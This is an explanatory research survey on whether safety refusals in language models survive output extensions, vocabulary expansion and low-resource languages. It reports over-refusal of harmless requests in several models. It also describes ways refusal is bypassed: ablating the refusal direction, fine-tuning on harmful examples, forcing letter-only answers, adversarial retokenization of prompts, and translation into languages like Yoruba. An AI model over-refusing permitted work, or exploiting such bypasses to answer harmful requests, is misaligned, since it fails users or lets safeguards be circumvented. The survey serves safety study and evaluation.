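# Safety training and new output vocabularies in language models

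## How a language model gains new outputs, and how it learned to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train most public models to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and a model declines by writing a sentence that says so. Many of these models have since gained outputs other than prose: they call software tools, mark objects in photographs, speak, draw pictures, steer robot arms and propose molecules. Developers usually taught the refusals in text and added the other outputs through separate training, so the refusals may not carry over to the new outputs. Whether they do depends on how a model produces an output and on what refusal training changed in the model.

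### Tokens, the output head and the softmax

A language model reads and writes tokens. In a text model, a token is a word or a piece of one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has no single token for "Frodo", so it writes the name as "F", "ro" and "do". In a model extended beyond text, a token can also be a code for a slice of sound, a patch of an image or a movement. A model's output vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can produce.

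At each step the network condenses everything so far into a list of numbers, the vector $h$. The last matrix of the model, the output head, holds one vector of weights $e_i$ for each token $i$. Multiplying the two gives the token a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores of all $n$ tokens into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(h \cdot e_j)}$$

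The program that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities always sum to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls. A refusal begins with a high probability on tokens such as "I" or "Sorry" at the start of a reply.

### Three ways to add an output

The most literal extension enlarges the vocabulary. Pretraining fixes a model's list of tokens, as Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2026), in *Token Distillation*, point out, and a developer who wants more must add rows to the output head and find good starting values for them. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, worked out what one extra row does before any training. If $Z$ is the old sum in the denominator, the new token multiplies the probability of every old token by the same factor:

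$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(h \cdot e_{n+1})/Z}$$

The factor can be tiny. Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the smallest GPT-2 with near-zero weights, then used it to continue a sentence about why dogs are great. The output was "Aragorn" four times, then "Frodo", then "Aragorn" again. The model's scores for ordinary tokens happened to be large negative numbers, so the new tokens, with scores of about zero, received nearly all the probability. Starting each new row at the average of the existing rows prevents this, because each new row then adds at most $Z/n$ to the denominator.

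Hewitt was not writing about safety, but the formula multiplies every old token's probability by the same factor, so enlarging the head does not change the ratio between refusing and complying openers, at least until a new token appears in the text. If refusal in text weakens after vocabulary expansion, the training that followed is the more likely cause.

A second kind of extension adds no tokens and teaches the model to arrange existing ones in a new output form. For example, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, can locate an object by writing four numbers in JSON, a plain-text data format. The digits are ordinary text tokens, and their meaning depends on a convention. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) reads the numbers from Qwen2.5-VL as pixels and those from its successor, Qwen3-VL, as thousandths of the image's width or height. Tool calls are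 also text, which a program parses and executes. In principle, the model can always write a sentence instead of using the format.

Other systems bypass the vocabulary with a separate head that returns continuous values. *Groundbench* (2026), a benchmark for outlining objects, contrasts coordinates written as text with dense masks, which usually need a separately trained specialist decoder. Such a head has no softmax over words, so none of its outputs means "no" unless its designers reserve a value for it.

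### What refusal training changes

A newly pretrained model only continues text. To make it refuse, developers train it further on a smaller dataset of harmful requests paired with written refusals, a step called fine-tuning. They usually then train it to raise the probability of replies people prefer relative to replies they reject. Three findings from 2023 and 2024 still shape how researchers think about the resulting model, though later work has amended each.

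The oldest explanation, from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) in *Jailbroken*, is that pretraining uses far more varied data than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training never covered. They called this mismatched generalisation. Their main example was Base64, an encoding of text as strings of letters and digits: GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow encoded requests, and complied with some that they refused in plain English. They also listed requests for unusual output formats such as JSON. For outputs, the explanation was more a conjecture than a finding, since in their Base64 tests the encoding of the request mattered more than the encoding of the reply. Wei and colleagues also described a different cause of failure, competing objectives, in which an instruction that the model has learned to follow conflicts with its training to refuse. The clearest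 example is an instruction to reply without any of the usual words of refusal.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. The paper compared chat models with their base versions over the course of harmful answers and found that the two differed mostly in those tokens. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its replies were started with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training needed only to supply the opening. Such shallow protection was easy to remove, and fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples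 raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why safety training acts mostly on the opening tokens of a refusal. In the output head, the update for the correct token is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", the base model predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well, so most of the learning comes from the opening tokens. The proof assumes that $p$ gets close to 1, but in the Llama models the team measured, it levelled off nearer 0.5, so the argument probably describes only a tendency.

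Safety training can also affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. A training schedule in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before it commits to an answer, which spreads the effect of training over that assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that ordinary chat models retain a usable safety signal well into a reply, and that re-inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn exposes it. New outputs remain a concern because, if training mostly raised the odds of "I cannot" at the start of a reply, it had little effect on replies that start with a bracket or a sound code.

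The third finding is about the model's internals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's internal activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one mean from the other. The resulting vector $r$ is the refusal direction. With $\hat{r}$ as the same vector scaled to length 1, they erased it from every activation $x$:

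$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

Erasing $r$ made 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, comply with most harmful requests. Adding $r$ made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga.

Refusal now seems to involve more than one direction in a model's activations. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found a cone of directions that control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. Many pairs of these directions were only moderately similar, but pushing a model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026),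 separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusing. A model can therefore answer a request even when its activations mark that request as harmful.

There is also evidence that the refusal mechanism forms late in training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced it through the training of OLMo-3, whose checkpoints are public. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model (1 would mean identical). In a causal test, refusal responded to a narrow cue for harm and was largely unaffected by the model's broader representation of moral content. That test covered one model and 42 pairs of requests, and a less direct comparison suggested that Llama behaves differently.

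All this work concerns replies in text, though researchers have since also measured the refusal direction during tool use. Refusal training shaped the link between that direction and words like "Sorry", but it could not have shaped the weights of tokens added to a model afterward. Later training on harmless data does nothing in particular to make those weights respond to the direction.

### Three ways the transfer can fail

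Extending a language model to a new output can go wrong in three ways. First, training for the new output may erode refusal in text, so that the extended model answers questions the original declined. More careful fine-tuning addresses this. Second, the model may still refuse a request in text but carry out the same request in the new output. Training on examples of refusal in the new output may extend refusal to it. Third, the new output may give the model no way to decline, which only a change to the interface can fix.

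An invented example shows how a missing exit works. A model with added image tokens receives a harmful request, and its next-token probabilities come to 0.90 for tokens that open a refusal, 0.06 for tokens that open a compliant text and 0.04 for all the new tokens together. If the program samples freely, the reply opens with a refusal nine times in ten. Now let the interface accept only tokens from the new set $N$. The program discards everything else and rescales what is left:

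$$p(i \mid N) = \frac{p(i)}{\sum_{j \in N} p(j)} = \frac{p(i)}{0.04}$$

A new token that had a probability of 0.03 now has 0.75, one that had 0.01 has 0.25, and the refusal openers have zero. The strength of the original refusal no longer matters, because the result would be the same if the new tokens had held 0.0004 in total instead of 0.04, in the same proportions. Image generators that start every picture from a fixed start-of-image token impose this kind of constraint. A token in $N$ that means "declined" would help, but only if training had taught the model to use it. If that token held 0.02 of the 0.04, the model would decline half the time.

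The closest measured counterpart uses softer pressure, an instruction to reply with only a letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It used questions that the model refused in most of ten attempts without the answer options. With the options restored, the model still gave a probability of about 0.5 to "I", the usual first token of its refusals. Adding the instruction cut that to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. A sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left much of the refusal in place.

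Here the model was free to write "I", but its probabilities changed, so refusal failed to control this form of output even with old tokens and no extra training. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with that reading. On questions that the model mostly refused, their similarity to the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version and about 0.035 in the multiple-choice version, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that most favoured answer letters, refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Qwen3-8B reacted to the letter instruction in the same way, but disabling heads did not restore its refusals, so the mechanism may not be general.

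The result also complicates the coverage explanation. A letter is an ordinary output, and the trigger was an instruction to use a format, so the result resembles competing objectives at least as much as mismatched generalisation. When a model complies in a new form, the cause could be missing safety data or obedience to the format instruction, and telling these apart requires a study that varies the instruction.

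### Erosion in text

Erosion has the longest record of the three failures. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared Vicuna-7B, a text-only chat model, with LLaVA-7B, a VLM whose developers made it by fine-tuning Vicuna on conversations about images. LLaVA takes images in but still replies in text. Both models received the same written questions with no image, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra training on refusal in text. Of the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest, a benchmark for both too little and too much refusal, Vicuna answered 19 (9.5%) and LLaVA answered 53 (26.5%).

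LLaVA also answered more of XSTest's 250 safe questions, which only sound dangerous (how to "shoot" a photo, for instance). It answered 91.2% of them, compared with Vicuna's 74.0%. The training therefore made the model more compliant in general, which was an improvement on the safe questions. Some of the training data was unsafe. An automatic filter flagged 247 examples, and a 7B model retrained without them still answered 22.5% of the unsafe questions. In the 13B pair, the share of unsafe questions answered rose less, from 5.5% to 10.0%, and retraining on the cleaned data lowered it to 6.5%. Benign fine-tuning (further training on harmless data) probably accounts for much of the damage to the smaller model and rather little of the damage to the larger one.

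These are old models, and newer evidence suggests that the training method matters considerably. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, then tracked 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and bias. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, shifted the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's own solutions, shifted them by 1.53. These averages count improvements and losses alike, and the two were about equally common, so they measure instability rather than harm. But supervised fine-tuning also moved the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests closer together, and refusal behaviour changed along with that distance (a correlation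 of 0.81). Penalising departures from the original model roughly halved the average shift in the two models trained this way. None of this training added an output, but the results are relevant to extensions because developers typically build VLMs with supervised fine-tuning, the method with the larger side effects.

Text-only tests can also understate the damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a VLM fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful image examples had a misalignment score of about 41 on text questions and about 71 on questions with images. The harmful training data makes this a harsher case than LLaVA's, but good results on text questions evidently don't establish that a model is safe when given images.

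### Measuring whether refusal transfers

To find out whether refusal governs a new output, a researcher has to hold the request constant. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, provide a good template. They built 15,401 matched pairs, each with one image and one harmful question, and asked for the answer once in text and once as a point or a box on the image. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the difference between the two rates is the refusal gap:

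$$\text{refusal gap} = R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{new}}$$

Without matching, the gap would mix the effect of the output form with differences between the two sets of questions. Even with matching, a model that refuses everything has a gap of zero, so the test also needs harmless requests in both forms to measure how often the model refuses them, which is called over-refusal. Shayegani and colleagues made some of their harmless requests by taking a question that invited a stereotype and adding a neutral sentence that gave enough evidence to identify the right person. Without such controls, Vicuna's refusal rate would have made it look cautious, when it also refused about a quarter of XSTest's safe questions.

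Declining and being unable to answer usually look different in text, but they may look the same when the output is a box or a sound. Shayegani and colleagues count an explicit refusal, an empty answer or a box around a clearly irrelevant object as declining. Including irrelevant boxes is generous, since a model that locates objects poorly would sometimes look safe by accident. They report accuracy on 982 ordinary pointing tasks alongside the refusal rates. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, which is not a safety study, puts every answer without four coordinates, including refusals, into a single "unparsable" class. When the requested object was in the image, the two Qwen models gave unparsable answers at most 0.22% of the time. Because ordinary failures were so rare, a burst of unparsable replies to harmful requests would probably consist of refusals.

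Subtracting the failure rate on harmless requests matters more when the model often fails to produce usable output in the new form. Suppose 40 of 100 harmful requests in that form produce no usable output. If 35 of 100 matched harmless requests also fail, only about five of the 40 failures look like refusal. If the interface accepts only new tokens and none of them signals refusal, the refusal rate must be zero. The gap then equals the refusal rate in text, and it results from the interface's design rather than from anything the model failed to learn.

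## Adding word pieces for a new language

Developers usually enlarge a model's vocabulary to support a language that its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, handles badly. In *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), Mehta, Subramani and colleagues found that Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for a passage in Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same passage in English. A model writes one token per step, so its Odia replies are slow and expensive. Adding whole words and longer word pieces to the vocabulary lets the model write the same reply in fewer steps.

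Adding word pieces for a new language stays closer to ordinary text than any other way of extending a model's output. The model keeps its old tokens and gains new ones, so it can always write a refusal. It is less clear whether the model still refuses in English after the extra training, and whether it refuses when it reads and writes the new tokens.

### How the expansion works

Conversations for training a chat model are scarce in many languages. One public collection has only 472 hand-annotated examples in Burmese. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced ElChat, a method for adapting chat models with plain web text, which contains no marked instructions or replies.

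It begins with a standard vocabulary expansion. The team trained a separate tokenizer with 50,000 entries on text in the target language. They took the 10,000 most frequent tokens that the chat model lacked and gave each one a new row in both the output head and the input embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Each new row started as the average of the rows for the existing tokens that had spelled the same string. The team then trained the enlarged model to predict the next token on 500 million tokens of web text, updating only the input embedding, the output head and the two layers nearest each end of the network.

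The averaging has a simple consequence for the output. Suppose the old tokenizer spelled a word with $N$ pieces, $t_1$ to $t_N$. With $h$ and $e_i$ as in the softmax formula, the score of the new token is

$$h \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_{t_i}\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h \cdot e_{t_i}$$

The new token's initial score is the mean of its pieces' scores. Because the softmax takes the exponential of each score, the token's initial probability is roughly the geometric mean of the pieces' probabilities. If two pieces have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, the new token starts at about 0.001.

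Pieces of Amharic script are very unlikely in an English reply. If each of the 10,000 new tokens has a probability of one in a hundred million, together they take up about one ten-thousandth of the total probability, and an opening such as "I cannot" stays almost as likely as before. So any large change in the model's English behaviour again more likely comes from the later training.

The reasoning holds for one step and a fixed $h$. But a prompt in Amharic now reaches the network as fewer, averaged vectors, which changes $h$, and small shifts can add up over a long reply. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) reports the combined effect, measured during the development of LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small Liquid AI model for phones and laptops. The team added 61,866 tokens by averaging and tested the model before any retraining. Its mean score on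 eight benchmarks fell from 44.7 to 38.9, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Arabic fell from 51.4% to 32.9%. On one set of programming problems, the success rate fell from 51.8% to 34.2%, although the new tokenizer splits code almost exactly as the old one did.

That expansion was six times the size of ElChat's and covered many languages at once, so ElChat's models may not have lost as much at this stage. Still, averaging alone does some damage, and it may be a poor starting point for some scripts. Mehta and colleagues derived the new rows from the model's internal activations instead, and scored about 20 points higher than with simpler methods in several languages with non-Latin scripts.

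### What the training cost in English

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately to Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. They compared the original chat model with plain expansion (new tokens plus training), ElChat (plain expansion plus two repairs) and an older method called the chat vector. An appendix includes a control, the chat model trained on the same text with no new tokens.

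The chat vector comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*. They subtracted the weights of a base model, which has had no chat training, from those of its chat version. They then added the difference to a copy of the base model that had since trained on another language:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{adapted base}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The difference between the base and chat models is supposed to carry the ability to converse and to decline requests, so developers don't have to repeat the chat training in the new language. The method needs both versions, but some developers publish only the chat version. ElChat works without the base version.

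The table gives mean scores over the seven languages, first for Qwen2.5 and then for Llama 3.1. IFEval and GSM8K are in English, and the other three tests are translated into the target language.

| Version | IFEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | ImplicitHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Training, no new tokens | 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
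| Plain expansion | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.51 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| Chat vector | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.16 |
| ElChat | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.70 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.37 | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.13 |

IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions with verifiable requirements, such as a word limit. Plain expansion cut the score roughly in half. The control's score fell slightly more, so the loss comes from the training on web text rather than the new tokens.

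The results were different on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where the models with new tokens scored about 16 points below the control. The most extreme case was Llama 3.1 adapted to Telugu, which solved 84% of these English problems originally, 45% after training without new tokens, and 7% after training with them. One possible reason is that the models use the new tokens even when writing English. When the expanded Qwen2.5 models translated into English, at most 71% of the tokens they wrote came from the original vocabulary, except with ElChat, where the figure was 95%. New tokens could presumably appear in English refusals too.

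The control is imperfect because every model trained on 500 million tokens and a new token covers more text than an old one, so the expanded models probably trained on more text in the target language. The share of the loss due to new tokens also varies by model. Qwen3 14B, which the team tested in three of the languages, had a smaller loss. Its IFEval score fell from 0.65 to 0.61 without new tokens and to 0.55 with them, so the new tokens account for 0.06 of the 0.10 drop.

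Other work supports the view that training causes much of the problem. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained the chat model OLMo 2 on unlabelled text in five languages without changing its vocabulary. Updating every weight reduced the 7B model's performance in English chat and instruction-following by 34.1%. They then ran the original model on 500 samples of its old instruction data and, before training, froze the half of the columns in each weight matrix that contributed most. This reduced the loss to 5.9% and preserved English safety scores better than any other adaptation method they tried. Refusal can be forgotten in the same way. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data.

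### Merging and copying

ElChat's two repairs need no further training. The first merges the expanded model with the original chat model, layer by layer. In the first and last layers, the merged weights are 70% expanded model and 30% original. In the second and second-to-last layers, the split is even. The middle layers are the same in both models, so merging doesn't change them. The team blended the weights along an arc, but a plain weighted average worked about as well.

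Merging cannot cover the input embedding or the output head, because the two models have different vocabularies. ElChat's second repair fixes part of these layers by copying the original rows for a few special tokens back into the expanded model. Chat models use these tokens to mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. The web text contained none of them, so every training step could only lower their scores in favour of the token that did come next.

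The two repairs, merging and copying, work best together. Llama 3.1 scored 0.47 on IFEval with both, 0.34 without merging, and 0.39 without copying. The drops were larger on GSM8K, from 0.58 to 0.40 without merging and to 0.37 without copying.

ElChat restored some of Qwen2.5's open-ended chat ability but little of Llama 3.1's. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares replies with those of GPT-4, the original Qwen2.5 won 30.8% of the time. Plain expansion reduced this to 2% to 4%, and ElChat raised it to about 16%. The original Llama 3.1 won 34.4% of the time, but the ElChat version won only 2% to 3%, hardly better than plain expansion. A model that has lost this much chat ability may well also have lost some of its ability to refuse harmful requests.

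Copying the markers might help refusal in particular, because *Any-Depth Alignment* exposed a model's safety signal by re-inserting the markers that open the assistant's turn. None of the ElChat experiments measured refusal, so they cannot show whether copying the markers helps it.

### What the safety scores measure

The safety results look encouraging at face value. Scores on ToxiGen and ImplicitHate rose in nearly every language and with every method, and TruthfulQA rose by about 20 points in Qwen2.5. The main exceptions were in Llama 3.1, where the TruthfulQA score fell with plain expansion and with the chat vector. ElChat kept Llama's average score level, but the changes in individual languages ranged from a gain of 25 points in Telugu to a loss of 31 in Gujarati.

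These tests do not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. TruthfulQA scores whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, and ToxiGen and ImplicitHate compare the probabilities it assigns to benign and hateful sentences. None of the three includes harmful requests, so a model could score perfectly on all of them and still explain how to build a weapon when asked.

It is also doubtful that the scores measure safety, even in a loose sense. After training without new tokens, Llama 3.1 scored 0.00 on TruthfulQA in Amharic and Tamil but 0.94 in Sinhala. Differences this large probably reflect some habit in how the model answers and have little to do with truthfulness. On ToxiGen, more than half of the improvement depended on the new tokens. In Qwen3 nearly all of it did, with a mean score of 0.11 before training, 0.11 after training without new tokens and 0.26 after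 plain expansion. New tokens change how many pieces a sentence is split into, and so how its probability is calculated, which means that part of the apparent gain in safety may be an artefact of the new splits.

Direct evidence shows that probability-based tests can miss serious damage after a vocabulary expansion. Smith and colleagues first retrained only the new rows of their enlarged model on 600 billion tokens, then the whole network on another 400 billion. They also report two variants that went wrong.

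In one variant, the first stage trained every row of the embedding, including those copied from the old model, instead of only the new rows. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 61.3% either way. But training every row lowered the success rate on programming problems from 43.9% to 1.8%, and the share of outputs that passed a check for endless repetition from 92% to 19%.

In the other variant, the second stage used mostly English text. MMLU was again unharmed, at 64.9% compared with 64.7% for the balanced mixture, but accuracy on a set of English maths problems was 27.0% instead of 61.8%. A multiple-choice test like MMLU only checks which option gets the highest probability, so the model can still choose correctly when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

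A model has to generate text to refuse a request. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate only rank ready-made sentences by probability, much as MMLU ranks letters, so they could miss the loss of refusal in the same way. Liquid AI mostly avoided this problem by enlarging the vocabulary before post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to converse and to refuse. The model therefore learned any refusals from that stage with the new tokens already in place. ElChat, by contrast, expands the vocabulary of a model that has already finished its refusal training.

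No published study appears to have tested the same chat model's refusal before and after a vocabulary expansion. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who report that models with a chat vector decline inappropriate requests in the target language. One of their models was Chinese-LLaMA, whose developers had added Chinese tokens to Llama's vocabulary. In a related test on Llama 2 13B, they gave models toxic and milder openings in Chinese. The continuations were toxic 4% of the time for a chat model trained further on Chinese text, and 1% for an adapted base model with the chat vector added. This suggests that adding the chat vector after language training protects better than training a chat model further on the new language. But the test did not measure compliance with harmful requests, and it did not include the chat model before its Chinese training.

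Researchers could now run the missing test using the prompts from *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tests models with harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones in languages that include Amharic and Bengali, two of ElChat's seven languages. Giving these prompts to the original chat model, the control without new tokens and the expanded model would show how much refusal each step removes. The harmless prompts would let researchers distinguish refusals from gibberish.

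### The same text in different tokens

Expansion also changes a model's input. After ElChat adds its tokens, the tokenizer splits the same Amharic request into a different sequence. A recent experiment suggests that this difference could affect whether the model refuses.

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, "hotwire" can be split into "hot" and "wire", or into "h", "ot", "w" and "ire". Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, gave chat models harmful requests split in these unusual ways. Their main model was OLMo-2-7B, and they repeated part of the work on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. A separate classifier judged whether each reply was unsafe.

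With the normal tokens, OLMo-2 gave no unsafe replies to the 200 test requests. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens to the prompt, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe reply. With splits selected by a search to elicit unsafe replies, the rate was 40.0%. The text of the requests was byte-for-byte identical throughout. The exact rates depend on the classifier.

To find out what had failed, Wolf and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. It detected every harmful prompt in normal tokens, 60.3% in random splits and 31.7% in the selected splits. The accuracy of a second probe, which identified the topic of the request, fell from 76.2% to 57.1% with random splits and did not fall further with the selected ones. The model's activations evidently still carried some information about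 the topic, while the signal for refusal weakened.

The team then added a refusal direction back into the activations for the 80 prompts whose selected splits had produced unsafe replies. The model refused 78.7% of them, and the unsafe rate fell to 5.0%. A random direction of the same length left that rate at 92.5%. So the model could still refuse, but the unusual tokens had failed to trigger refusal. ElChat also leaves the middle of the network unchanged but alters its input, so a similar failure is conceivable there.

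Wolf and colleagues fixed most of the weakness by training the model on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests to respond to re-split prompts as it did to normal ones. The success rate of the selected splits fell from 40.0% to 2.0%. Over-refusal barely changed in OLMo-2, but all the trained Llama-3.2-3B models refused more harmless prompts than before.

The experiment is only a partial guide to vocabulary expansion. Wolf and colleagues changed how the prompt was split but added no tokens, and the model replied in its usual ones, so their results cannot show whether a model still refuses when it can reply in new tokens. They also broke words into smaller pieces that rarely appeared in the model's training data, whereas expansion joins small pieces into larger ones and then trains the model on hundreds of millions of tokens in the new form.

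This training might reconnect the new tokens to refusal, but one of their results suggests that harmless text may not be enough. When they trained OLMo-2 on re-split harmless requests alone, its final-layer activations for re-split harmful prompts moved about three quarters of the way back to normal, but the selected splits still succeeded 31.5% of the time. The model had learned to process the unusual tokens much like the usual ones, but this mostly did not restore refusal. ElChat's web text contains no refusals.

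## Refusal in languages with little safety training

A model can usually write Yoruba or Tajik with the tokens it already has. Its pretraining text probably contained some of each language, but its safety training was mostly in English, so it has had little or no training in writing refusals in such languages.

Models seem to have one main refusal mechanism, but requests in languages with little training data often fail to trigger it. The evidence so far partly supports both positions researchers have taken. Some hold that all languages share a single refusal mechanism, so safety training in English produces refusal in every language. Others hold that refusal is tied to English and a few other well-covered languages, and weakens as a language becomes more distant from them and its data scarcer.

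Most of this evidence comes from experiments that change the language of the prompt. Models tend to reply in the same language, so these experiments usually change the input and output languages together.

### How much refusal is lost

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 records, of languages with little text and few tools for training models. The recurring finding is that safety behaviour learned in well-resourced languages weakens in low-resource ones. For example, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that harmful replies were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in well-resourced ones.

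The size of the loss varies widely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages and gave them to three chat models. They translated the replies back into English and used the WildGuard classifier to detect whether the model had refused. The table shows the percentage of requests each model did not refuse in six of the languages.

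| Model | English | German | Polish | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Results for Yoruba, which has some 47 million native speakers, are far worse than for the other languages. These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, because any reply that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, even a confused one.

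Not every newer model has this gap. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports how often models gave unsafe answers to 200 English requests and to translated variants of them in 60 languages. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 0.5% in English and 0.4% in translation. For Olmo-3.1-32B, it rose from 0% to 13.7%. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 13.0% to 5.3%, so English results do not reliably predict even the direction of the change. The translated variants also reworded the requests, so language is not the only difference, and an average over 60 languages can hide very high rates in a few of them.

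GPT-OSS-20B also looked safe, with 0.4% in translation, but it refused 32% of the matched harmless requests. Human raters agreed that a request was harmless only 65% of the time, so the true over-refusal rate may be lower. Over-refusal in other models depends heavily on the language. According to *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, one version of Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. A model with little safety training in a language can evidently comply with harmful requests and also refuse harmless ones.

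The results for West African languages are alarming, but the evidence is weak. Faruna (2026) reports in *LSR* that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. There were only 14 requests per language, and they were not translations of each other. The English requests were blunt, while many of the others had a historical or cultural framing. The refusal detector also searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a longer refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

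### One direction for many languages

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from moving the refusal direction between languages. Wang and colleagues extracted a direction separately in each language, using Arditi and colleagues' subtraction method. Of the harmful requests, they kept only those for which the model assigned more than half of its first-token probability to typical refusal openers in that language. They then compared vectors from different layers and positions and chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most.

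Erasing the English direction while the model read and answered requests in another language sharply raised compliance in every safety-aligned language, meaning every language in which the model normally refuses reliably. This should have made little difference in German, for example, if refusal in German relied on separate machinery. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one. In the three models tested this way, erasing any of them brought compliance close to 90% or above across the other safety-aligned languages. Gemma's compliance in Yoruba rose from about 58% to over 90%.

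Adding the direction tests the opposite effect. At one layer, the team replaced each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction from the source language and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. With the English direction added, Gemma complied with no harmful requests in most languages. In Yoruba its compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

These experiments show that refusal in many languages depends on nearly the same direction, but not that a harmful request in each language will activate it. Erasing the direction shows whether existing refusals depend on it, so erasing it will change little in Yoruba if the model rarely refuses in that language.

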